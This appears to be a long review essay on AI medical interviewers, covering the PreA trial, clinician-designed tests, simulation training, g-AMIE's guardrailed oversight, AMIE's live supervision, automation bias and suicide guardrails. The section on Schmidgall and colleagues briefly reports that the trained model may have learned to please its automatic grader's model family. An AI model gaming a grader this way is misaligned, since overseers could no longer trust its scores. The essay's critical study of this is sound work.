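*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes PreA, a chatbot for hospital outpatients, many of whom see a specialist without a referral from a primary care doctor. PreA takes the patient's history by voice or text, then writes the specialist a report with one to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. It runs on GPT-4o mini, the same model as Jung and colleagues' interviewer. Its developers adapted PreA through its prompts and the software around the model.

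PreA's developers refined the chatbot in two stages. In the first, 120 patients and caregivers, 38 nurses, 36 community health workers and 15 physicians from 11 provinces tested it, partly by trying to provoke harmful or biased replies. The developers revised it after each round of feedback. In the second stage, PreA interviewed simulated patients who had trouble understanding medical information. Five raters, four of them physicians, scored the conversations for qualities such as clarity, thoroughness and friendliness, and two primary care physicians scored the reports. The developers revised the chatbot again if a score fell below 3 out of 5.

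Local stakeholders wanted short interviews, so PreA's developers aimed for eight to ten exchanges. Primary care physicians helped them focus on the most informative questions, which cut pilot interviews roughly in half, to four minutes or less. In the workshops, the developers also learned that ordinary medical notes often leave out a patient's other illnesses, so they designed PreA's report to include them.

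This was progressive learning done by hand, much like the work on AMIE's prompts before the Boston trial. It ended when the developers froze the chatbot, before the first patient enrolled in the PreA trial. Physicians and nurses made up only 53 of the 209 people in the first stage, so much of what PreA learned may have come from patients.

### What the PreA trial found

The trial ran from February to April 2025 at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists from 24 medical disciplines. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned patients to three groups and analysed the results of 2,069. Of these, 691 used PreA on their own before seeing the specialist, 689 used it with help from a medical assistant, and 689 did not use it.

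Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). They were no shorter for patients who had an assistant's help with PreA (3.17 minutes on average), so most people could apparently manage it by themselves.

The consultation is only part of the time that PreA affects:

| Average time per patient | PreA alone | No PreA |
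|---|---|---|
| Patient talks to PreA | 3.51 minutes | none |
| Specialist reads the report | 0.25 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialist's total | 3.39 minutes | 4.48 minutes |
| Patient's total, without waiting | 6.65 minutes | 4.41 minutes |

The specialist saves about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%, after accounting for reading time, but the patient spends over two minutes more. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that PreA partly shifts work from doctors to patients. This may not burden patients much here, since the participating doctors' patients waited more than half an hour on average and could use PreA in the meantime.

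The ratings also favoured PreA. On a scale from 1 to 5, specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 with PreA and 1.73 without it. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it. But the report without PreA contained only the patient's age and sex, and as Basu notes, almost any structured history would look useful compared with that. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

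It is harder to tell whether PreA took good histories. Its account agreed with the specialist's notes in 65.8% of the cases experts checked, and outright disagreement was rare, but many of the remaining cases had no notes to compare. Experts rated PreA's histories 4.73 out of 5 and the specialists' notes 2.93. The ratings included cases where the specialist had written nothing, so the gap partly reflects how little busy doctors write down. The trial did not check diagnoses against an independent standard or count the important findings that PreA missed.

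The trial also excluded people with psychological disorders, so the office worker could not have taken part, and we can't assume that a four-minute interview would suit her.

### Did the co-design cause these results?

The trial does not show whether clinicians' input made the chatbot better, because its control group had no chatbot. A specialist who already knows the history can skip some questions, no matter who wrote the chatbot's prompt. GPT-4o mini with a one-paragraph prompt might have shortened consultations just as much. To find out, Tao and colleagues would have needed another group of patients who used that simpler version.

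They did compare PreA with a different version before the trial, using simulated patients. For this version, they fine-tuned PreA on transcripts of 515 real consultations from clinics in the same 11 provinces. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients that the developers had kept aside, and experts scored the reports without knowing which version had produced them:

| Average score out of 5 | PreA | PreA fine-tuned on local consultations |
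|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version failed to offer a diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. Its tone also became unfriendly.

Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design works better than passively collecting local data. But both versions they compared started from the co-designed chatbot, so the experiment only shows that fine-tuning on these transcripts made it worse. The researchers explain that the fine-tuned model followed the patterns in the transcripts whenever these conflicted with the co-designed prompts. The experts who scored the reports had also scored PreA during its development, so its developers had already revised it to meet these experts' standards.

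The result is still a reason to be careful about training on recorded consultations. These averaged between about a minute and a half and four minutes, depending on the location. That is too short for a full history, so a model that imitates hurried doctors learns to leave things out. Suppose the psychiatrist is too busy one afternoon to ask about school. The interviewer would learn to skip that question from a transcript of the appointment, but would learn to ask it from her written correction.

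A companion trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), does not isolate the effect of co-design either, because it gave all 2,113 participants the same co-designed chatbot and varied only whether they first received lessons in using it. The pilot work is more informative, because early feedback caught a problem that reviewing transcripts of completed conversations would have missed. Poor internet connections in mountainous areas meant that only four of ten people completed their consultation, and the engineers then made the chatbot work better on weak networks.

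### Clinicians as authors of the test

Clinicians can also influence an interviewer by deciding what a good interview must contain. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* describes a way for health systems to do this. Half the members of the Johns Hopkins University team that developed it were behavioural health professionals or trainees.

The clinical members created 12 fictional patients. For each one, they set the true answers to the same ten yes-or-no items, which cover family psychiatric history, work, home life, earlier treatment and use of alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. They also gave each patient a safety concern, such as a high risk of self-harm. A language model then played each patient. Since the true answers never change, a hospital can compare interviewers with very different styles on the same patient.

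In a pilot study, six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed one of two such patients for about 20 minutes. GPT-4o interviewed each patient five times and could send as many messages as the clinicians had sent on average. GPT-4o then read the transcripts and filled in a form about each patient.

| | 6 clinicians' interviews | 10 GPT-4o interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Items with the true answer "yes" that the interview brought out | 7 of 18 | 22 of 25 |
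| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Identified concern explored in enough detail | 2 of 3 | 3 of 9 |
| Answers given on topics the interview never raised | 5 | 21 |

GPT-4o was the better interviewer by the first two rows, but the third row suggests otherwise. In six of its ten interviews, the patient disclosed something worrying and GPT-4o changed the subject without acknowledging it. One clinician followed up a similar remark for six messages in a row. Following up like this leaves less time to ask about tobacco and cannabis, so a clinician can lose points on the ten items by using good judgment. Intakes at Johns Hopkins also routinely last more than an hour, and the clinicians had only a third of that time.

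The answers in the last row were all "no", and nearly all were right because "no" is the usual answer to such questions. A test that counted only correct answers would have rewarded guessing. The ten items also don't measure some skills, such as drawing a patient out with a statement instead of a question. One clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient answered more fully than they had answered the preceding question. Every message GPT-4o sent included a question.

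With so few interviews, some of these differences could be due to chance. The study also doesn't show whether clinicians' standards improve an interviewer, because the researchers did not change GPT-4o and test it again. They recommend rerunning the test after any major change to a model or prompt. A clinic could do this to check whether the psychiatrist's correction helped, but it would have to add an item about childhood attention, because none of the test's ten items covers it.

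### What happens when developers train a model to meet clinicians' standards?

Clinicians' standards helped shape both the training and the test in Schmidgall and colleagues' study. Clinicians designed the template for the training cases, and the scoring program drew on established measures of clinical skill. It deducted points if the model settled on a narrow diagnosis without asking about the main alternatives, the mistake in the office worker's interview. For testing, 54 psychiatrists reviewed 128 further cases, three per case. They judged whether each case was realistic and whether its diagnosis and scoring were right, and approved 127 after revisions.

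The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before training on 60 of the approved cases, giving both identical instructions. The psychiatrists who played the patients and the separate panel that graded the transcripts did not know which model conducted each interview.

| Psychiatrists' judgment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
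| Recommended communication behaviours shown | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Interviews with invented details | 5 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

All these improvements except the last were statistically significant. The largest gains in clinical skills were in history-taking, especially asking about past illnesses, which is an encouraging result for an AI interviewer. But a score of 3 means only "satisfactory", and the trained model's treatment plan still fell short in more than half of the cases. In a separate set of 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model failed to treat an emergency as urgent in 12.9%, down from 30.5% before training.

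Simulation exaggerated the benefit. Relative to the variation between cases, the gain was about three times as large with simulated patients and automatic grading as when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the interviews. The automatic grader was a Google model from the same family as the one that had scored the training interviews. When an OpenAI model graded the simulated interviews instead, the gain shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model may partly have learned to interview in ways that Google's models score highly.

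The model also lost points in training once it had sent 30 messages, but its median interview with psychiatrists was twice that long. Clinicians who set a limit should therefore check that the model stays within it when a person is typing the answers.

The study is good evidence that training in simulation can improve a psychiatric interviewer, but weaker evidence that the clinicians' contribution caused the improvement. The untrained model lacked the simulated conversations and the automatic scores as well as the clinicians' standards. Schmidgall and colleagues did not train a comparison model on cases and scoring rules that a language model had written without clinicians. They also did not ask psychiatrists to conduct the interviews, so it is unclear how a score of 3.04 compares with a resident's.

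### Do companies improve their systems after release?

Hippocratic AI, an American company, comes closest to a large-scale correction process. Its voice agents phone patients to follow up after treatment, explain care instructions and handle administrative tasks. They do not diagnose, so they are not AI interviewers in the sense used here, but the company's way of improving them could work for interviewers too.

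*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a preprint about this process, reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians tested four successive versions of the agent in more than 307,000 calls. Possible errors went through three levels of review. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3*, a company announcement, adds that the third main version drew on 1.85 million calls with patients, and that average patient satisfaction rose from 8.72 to 8.95 out of 10.

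The company has reported larger numbers since. Paudel, Schellenberger and colleagues (2026), who work there, mention over 500,000 test calls and 115 million conversations with patients. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* reports more than 725,000 test calls involving over 7,500 clinicians. For its fourth version, Hippocratic AI claims that 99.9% of interactions were free of errors and that none of the errors caused harm.

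These are the company's own figures, and they are better evidence of how much testing it does than of what the testing achieves. The fourth version also had a new conversation model, new speech software and new safety software, any of which could have reduced errors. The 0.23-point rise in satisfaction could also come from a more natural voice or a different mix of patients and calls. To separate these causes, the company would have to test the same software without the clinicians' corrections.

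Most of this feedback also comes from clinicians hired to test the agents. They can notice a wrong or rude answer during the call, but the psychiatrist discovered the missing question because she had to diagnose the patient afterwards.

Akido's ScopeAI is closer to clinical practice. Medical assistants conduct the visit, and the software produces a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a record of its reasons. A licensed provider reviews and approves every recommendation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. In *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, Pennic (2026) reports that the company has announced it is expanding the technology across 100 clinics and other services for a million patients. Providers at that many sites could produce a great deal of feedback, but it would improve later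 visits only if Akido used it to revise the software, and the number of clinics does not show whether Akido does this.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare the same AI interviewer on new patients with and without continuing clinician feedback. None of the studies above did this, though such a trial may exist elsewhere. The closest is the comparison of TCM-SEA with and without experts' explanations, but it used cases from books and had little to do with interviewing.

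Two registered trials have other aims. Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, compares patients who can use a chatbot before a hospital visit with patients who receive usual care. Like the PreA trial, it can show whether a chatbot helps, but not whether feedback improves it. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* examines how introducing a tool that organises patients' information for a specialist affects efficiency and medical decisions.

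The missing trial could start with three identical copies of an interviewer. Engineers would leave the first unchanged and improve the second using automatic scores and simulated patients. They would improve the third in the same way but also apply clinicians' corrections. Without the second copy, a benefit from ordinary engineering could be mistaken for a benefit from clinicians' feedback. All three should keep the same underlying language model, since a new model could change the results more than any correction.

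Each new patient would get one of the copies at random. Clinicians would comment on every interview without knowing which copy had conducted it, so they would put equal effort into all the patients. The engineers would apply the comments only to the third copy. The clinicians may eventually guess which copy is frozen, because it keeps making the same mistakes, so other clinicians should grade the transcripts.

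Besides the mistakes that clinicians corrected, the graders should record other essential questions the interviewer missed, false statements in the summary and the length of the interview. If they only checked for the question about school, the third copy would almost certainly win, even if it had stopped asking depressed patients about appetite. A later, thorough assessment of each patient could show whether the interview had pointed to the right diagnosis. The main comparison should include only patients who arrive after the last update, because the corrections were based on interviews with earlier patients.

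The number of patients depends on how common the mistake is. A standard approximation for comparing two copies is

patients needed per copy ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of interviews in which each copy makes the mistake. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the second copy fails to ask about childhood in 60% of interviews with adults who have trouble concentrating, and feedback reduces this to 40% for the third copy. The trial then needs about 95 such adults per copy, or 190 new patients per copy if half of all new patients have trouble concentrating. If feedback instead reduces a rarer mistake from 10% to 5% of relevant interviews, the trial needs about 430 relevant patients per copy, or 860 new patients if half are relevant.

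The PreA trial recruited more than 2,000 patients in 12 weeks at two large general hospitals. A single psychiatric clinic might need years to recruit that many, so several clinics would probably have to share one interviewer, and their clinicians would have to agree on which corrections to make.

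## Can physicians oversee the interviews and catch the mistakes?

An AI interviewer may improve with feedback, but it will still make mistakes, and a physician has to catch them. The physician can supervise the interview live or review it afterwards, which is called asynchronous oversight.

A physician who supervises an interview live can add a missing question while the patient is still there. But supervising a half-hour interview takes her half an hour, and she could have interviewed the patient herself in that time. A physician who reviews interviews later can fit them in between appointments and may need less time for each. If she finds a gap, though, someone has to contact the patient again.

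*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the telehealth company Alan supervises its chatbot. A general practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. This catches errors quickly, but the service can only grow as fast as the supply of physicians. Vedadi and colleagues therefore tested asynchronous oversight with a new version of AMIE.

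### How does g-AMIE leave the decisions to a physician?

The new version, g-AMIE, runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", because a fixed limit forbids the program to give individualized medical advice. This means any diagnosis of the particular patient, and any recommendation of tests, medicines, referrals or changes in lifestyle. The interview has three phases:

1. **Intake.** g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's history. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what it knows and decides whether to continue.
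2. **Validation.** It draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that could tell them apart, revising the list as it goes. It moves on when it is confident enough or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
3. **Conclusion.** It summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any errors, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

The second phase would be the right time to ask the office worker about school, but g-AMIE would be unlikely to ask unless ADHD was already on its list of possible diagnoses.

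A separate program, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues added it because worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one. If the agent finds medical advice in a reply, it tries up to three times to rewrite it.

It is not always clear what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, and all three agreed on only 80%. The developers put 11 of these turns into the guardrail agent's prompt as examples, and the agent then classified about 96% of the rest correctly. It may do worse on new conversations, because the developers also used this set to choose the prompt.

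After the interview, another program writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, and "objective" covers measurements such as temperature. "Assessment" gives the possible diagnoses with reasons, and "plan" lists tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up. The program writes the first two parts from the transcript, uses those to write the other two, and then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

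The overseeing physician sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side on a screen called the clinician cockpit. She can edit any part of the note and the message. She then either approves the message, which shares the diagnosis and plan with the patient, or asks for a follow-up consultation. All ten physicians who helped design the screen wanted the SOAP format and access to the transcript.

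The psychiatrist in the opening example was about to meet her patient, so she could fill the gap by asking one question. A physician overseeing g-AMIE may never speak to the patient, so she has more reason to notice gaps but a harder time filling them.

### What happened in 60 simulated cases?

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with patient actors and 60 scripted cases. An actor played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician in the early years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are not physicians, but they can diagnose and treat many conditions. Both groups of clinicians, with 20 members each, had to withhold medical advice, as g-AMIE did, and then write a SOAP note and a message to the patient.

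Another 20 physicians, with more experience, acted as overseers. They did not know who had conducted each interview, but may have guessed because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. A further 19 physicians, who had the correct answers, graded the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individualized medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
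| "Red-flag" questions covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as graded by a language model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Good overall result after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE withheld advice about as reliably as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, it said it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. The graders found no g-AMIE interview that definitely contained advice, but some were doubtful. In one, a patient gave a blood pressure reading, and g-AMIE said that a more detailed log would be helpful. Only one grader judged each interview, so another might have counted such remarks differently.

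Each case has ten red-flag questions, which could point to or rule out something important. g-AMIE asked more of them than the clinicians did, but still missed more than a third. Even a very good clinician would not ask all ten, so missing some is not in itself alarming.

Overseers took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE interview than physicians took to complete a full typed consultation in an earlier AMIE study. But the figure compares different physicians in different studies, and a clinic that normally sees patients in person might save less time because talking is faster than typing.

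Seven of the overseers later said that editing was mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. They also wanted options besides approving the message or requesting a follow-up, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

### Why does the test underestimate the clinicians?

Stutz and Harris (2025) warn in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly, because the researchers designed the task for an AI system. Physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong and what to do about it, but in the study they had to withhold this without being trained to do so. One physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy about plans to order blood work to adjust the dose of her medicine, which broke the study's rules but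 would be normal in a clinic.

The rule may also have made it harder for the physicians to question patients. Medical students often learn to take a history by testing possible diagnoses, so a physician who has to hide the diagnosis may struggle to choose the next question. Nursing courses emphasize the patient's history and experience more, which could partly explain why the other clinicians did better. They had also practiced longer, with a median of eight years for the nurse practitioners and six for the physician assistants, compared with 4.5 for the physicians.

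The clinicians also had to type everything themselves, while a language model can produce a long note in seconds. The study did not include clinicians who wrote with AI help. It therefore shows that g-AMIE is good at a job that suits it, but not that it takes better histories than physicians do in their own clinics.

### Did the overseers' edits improve the diagnoses?

The physicians overseeing g-AMIE mostly did not catch its mistakes. Their edits improved the diagnosis in about four of 60 cases (6.7%), made it worse in 13 (21.7%) and left its quality unchanged in 43. Edits helped more often when a human had written the draft, improving the diagnosis in 20% of cases drafted by physicians and 16.7% of those drafted by other clinicians.

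One reason is that g-AMIE's drafts were better to begin with. If the right diagnosis is already at the top of the list, an overseer can only leave it there or move it down. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that the overseers and the graders had different readers in mind. Nobody had told the overseers what kind of clinic they were working in or trained them for the task.

Overseers made many edits to shorten g-AMIE's notes. For example, they often deleted its reasons for the possible diagnoses. This gives a busy colleague less to read but makes the diagnosis harder to check. A grader who valued the explanation could reasonably give the shorter note a lower score.

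Other edits had clear medical value. Overseers added urgent care where g-AMIE had not recommended it and improved its follow-up plans. However, they tended to make its choice of tests worse. They also corrected false statements, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The researchers' own reading of the edits suggests that overseers consistently corrected such errors.

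The overseers were less good at noticing what a plan lacked. In one stomach ulcer case, the overseer added safety advice to g-AMIE's message to the patient, but the final plan did not specify a test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers, or name the acid-reducing drug and its dose. The final plans based on clinicians' drafts included these details. Across all g-AMIE cases, graders considered the overseer's decision appropriate only half the time, and they usually objected to the overseer's edits to the message to the patient.

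### What should an interviewer learn from such edits?

g-AMIE did not learn from the edits. Vedadi and colleagues describe no step in which an overseer's correction changed a later interview, and the labels that helped tune the guardrail agent came from the medical students. Some other systems do learn from the people who oversee them. One that Vedadi and colleagues describe is ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. When ASHABot cannot answer a question, nurse-midwives vote on an answer, and over time this improves its store of knowledge.

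Among the g-AMIE edits that changed the quality of a diagnosis, harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones by about three to one, though with only 17 such cases, the true ratio could be quite different. Nobody fed the edits straight back into the program, which may have been fortunate, because a system that treated every edit as a correction could easily have become worse.

This problem may also grow as an interviewer improves. When its drafts contain few real errors, physicians edit them mainly for taste. The number of edits might hardly fall, even though the interviewer could learn from fewer of them.

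Suppose the office worker's summary lists missed deadlines since childhood as a possible sign of ADHD, and a psychiatrist deletes the sentence. She may be correcting the summary because she tested for ADHD and ruled it out. Or she may prefer short summaries, have overlooked the evidence, or be rushing to finish before the next patient. The software records the same deletion in every case. Jeong and colleagues checked edits against the transcript to find unsupported additions, but that check would not identify her reason, because a deletion adds no claim to check.

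The clinic could ask the psychiatrist to pick a reason whenever she makes an edit that affects a diagnosis. A second clinician could then compare the original and edited summaries without knowing which came first. If the second clinician prefers the original, the edit can stay in that patient's summary, but the clinic should not use it to change the interviewer until the two clinicians have discussed it. Style edits need less checking, as long as they affect only the summaries this psychiatrist reads.

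Even good edits may not help much in improving the interviews. The overseers changed the subjective and objective parts of the notes least, and these parts record the patient's history. They changed the plan and the message to the patient more often. They also accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, although it had left out over a third of the red-flag questions on average. Many of those questions may have been unnecessary, but if one was important, the edited note probably wouldn't show that it was missed. A clinic that wants a better interviewer should therefore also ask its physicians what the AI should have asked.

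### What did live supervisors catch in Boston?

Brodeur and colleagues used live supervision in their study of 100 urgent care patients. The study had one arm, meaning that every patient used AMIE and there was no comparison group. Seven physicians took turns as supervisors, watching over a video call with their own camera and microphone off. They had to stop a chat in any of four situations:

- the patient might be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others;
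- the conversation with AMIE was causing the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

None of these occurred, although 100 chats are too few to rule out rare harms. The supervisor spoke to patients on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. (Digital Trends gives different counts for the *Lancet* version.) The first two show the advantage of live supervision, since both patients got an answer at once.

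But the stop rules cover danger and distress, so an incomplete history would not normally trigger them. The physicians who later graded the chats found a few with an inadequate family or medical history, none of which had been stopped. A clinic could therefore go months without a safety stop while its interviewer kept leaving out the same question.

AMIE's diagnoses were fairly good. Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who had seen their doctor, among the first three for 73, and at the top for 55. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so some of the diagnoses used to judge AMIE may be wrong.

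Graders who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in their lists of diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. However, the doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical records and see AMIE's transcript.

The doctors returned 60 surveys about individual patients, and in 16 they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's report. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. In 57%, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment. Some said in interviews that they now spent less of the visit collecting information and more verifying what AMIE had collected. That saves time if they do verify it, but the supervisors warned that doctors might rely on AMIE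 too much or fixate on its first idea.

The Boston data suggest that a clinic could not rely on the program's confidence to choose which interviews to check. AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, but its confidence was not related to whether it was right.

Live supervision also has practical drawbacks. Supervisors had to help some patients log in and share their screens, and device problems kept about 7% of those who enrolled from finishing. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative. The study excluded people with mental health complaints, so it provides little evidence of how a supervisor would manage with the office worker. One such complaint came up anyway because the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason on file.

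### Can a physician's hint make an AI system do worse?

A physician supervising the interview live might want to guide the program as well as stop it, for instance by typing "consider ADHD" halfway through. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such hints. GPT-4.1 wrote the hints in place of a human, and also played the patient, the doctor and a specialist. To write the hints, it was given the correct diagnosis, so the researchers could have it make a hint right or wrong on purpose.

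The simulated doctor talked to the patient for ten turns and could then consult the specialist for up to five more. After every turn, it named its best diagnosis. The researchers inserted the hint at the point where this diagnosis had changed most, because they expected the doctor to be easiest to influence there.

| Hint | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Right area of medicine | 56% |
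| Right area, with reasons | 60% |
| Wrong area, with or without reasons | 48% |

These differences are small. A similar experiment used 50 cases, and if this one did too, the drop from 50% to 48% would be a single case. Wrong hints did more damage in another set of 25 cases, which the researchers chose because the doctor's diagnosis shifted sharply in both conversations. In those cases, a wrong hint during the talk with the patient cut correct diagnoses from 60% to 32%, while a right hint without reasons left them at 60%.

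Liu and colleagues also claim that correct hints improved accuracy by up to 40%. The 40% figure seems to depend on a baseline accuracy of 19.0%, which they list for some groups of 25 cases. No whole number of cases out of 25 gives 19.0%, but four out of 21 does, and another of their experiments had 21 cases. They may have compared results from different sets of patients, so the claim needs checking.

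The simulated doctor did not always give in to a wrong hint. In one case, a patient taking haloperidol, an antipsychotic, was confused, feverish and stiff. The hint suggested a brain infection. The doctor took this seriously but returned to the correct diagnosis, a dangerous reaction to the drug.

Correct hints had a drawback too, because they made the doctor more likely to settle on a diagnosis early, sometimes without consulting the specialist. If a supervisor tells an interviewer to consider ADHD, it may ask about school but drop its questions about mood. The supervisor could reduce this risk by requesting a specific question instead of naming a disorder, but the experiment did not test this. It also does not show how often real physicians would give wrong hints, because a language model wrote every hint.

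### How often do physicians follow wrong advice from AI?

Oversight works only if the physician disagrees with the program when it is wrong. "Automation bias" is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, supposedly with help from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

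| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The product was fictitious, so these percentages do not apply directly to any real system.

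Language models can mislead physicians in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished, which about 70% did. The suggestions available were error-free for half the physicians and contained serious mistakes, inserted by the researchers, for the other half. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore ChatGPT.

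Explanations may not help much either. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the AI had used did not significantly reduce that loss. According to other work the review cites, real oversight requires that the physician have the knowledge to judge the output, the mental space to think about it, the authority to overrule it and an effective way to intervene. A psychiatrist with two minutes between appointments may have the knowledge and authority but not the mental space.

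Most of these experiments gave physicians a finished case or image. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks rather than a consultation in progress. Overseeing an interview could be harder because a psychiatrist cannot reread the transcript to find the answer to a question that nobody asked, whereas a radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the mammogram again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

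*AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, a trial in China, may show whether it is safer to give physicians only a summary of the patient's history or a summary that also proposes a diagnosis and treatment. The researchers plan to record whether physicians use, edit or discard the AI's draft, and to check the physicians' diagnoses against an expert's. With about 50 visits in each group, the trial may detect only large differences. Its registry entry of January 2026 contains no results.

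Over-reliance could even cancel out the benefit of teaching an interviewer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an interviewer omits an essential question in 20 of every 100 interviews, and the psychiatrist catches 80% of these omissions. Four patients per 100 are then never asked the question. Clinicians' feedback halves the omissions to ten, but the psychiatrist now finds so few that she reads less carefully and catches only half of them. Five patients per 100 are then never asked, one more than before the feedback.

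The psychiatrist's corrections would fall from 16 to five, which the clinic could mistake for progress. To check, it could occasionally add a practice interview, with a known omission and no real patient, to the ones she reads. It would do this with her agreement and record how often she notices the omission. She could also list the possible diagnoses from the transcript before she opens the program's list. That takes a minute or two, but if ADHD is on her list and not on the program's, she will know to ask about it.

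## What should the interviewer do when a patient mentions suicide or trauma?

If the interviewer forgets to ask the office worker about school, the psychiatrist can ask a week later with little lost, but a week may be too long to wait to ask whether she has thought about suicide. The clinicians in Jung and colleagues' study, who read interviews with simulated patients, disagreed about how far an AI interviewer should pursue subjects such as suicide.

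### Should the program ask at all?

Some of the clinicians wanted the program to ask openly about suicide and trauma, at least inside a hospital. Their best reason is that suicidal thoughts are a symptom of depression, so an interview that avoids them cannot properly assess it. One clinician added that patients sometimes hide such experiences from a doctor, and that "some people may find it easier to respond to an AI". This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

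Other clinicians worried about how patients would react to such questions. One said that reactions to questions about sexual assault or abuse can be "explosive" and could lead to self-harm, and that an AI could not manage this. A clinician who sees a patient becoming upset can stop, stay with her and get help, whereas a chat program can only send more text or call somebody. Another clinician would let the program raise these subjects briefly, as long as it told patients there are limits to what it can respond to.

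The two groups were partly thinking of different questions. If a patient has thoughts of ending her life, someone may need to see her now. The details of an assault are rarely that urgent, and the psychiatrist can ask about them in person.

### The three proposed guardrails

Jung and colleagues propose three guardrails, designed for hospitals because staff there can reach the patient quickly:

1. **Limit the depth.** The program confirms only the minimum it needs to suspect a disorder, such as whether the patient has suicidal thoughts. A clinician asks the rest.
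2. **Let the patient choose.** The patient decides how much to say, and the program offers to leave the details for the clinician.
3. **Stop and alert.** If the patient shows signs of severe distress, the program stops exploring the subject and alerts a clinician or hands over to one.

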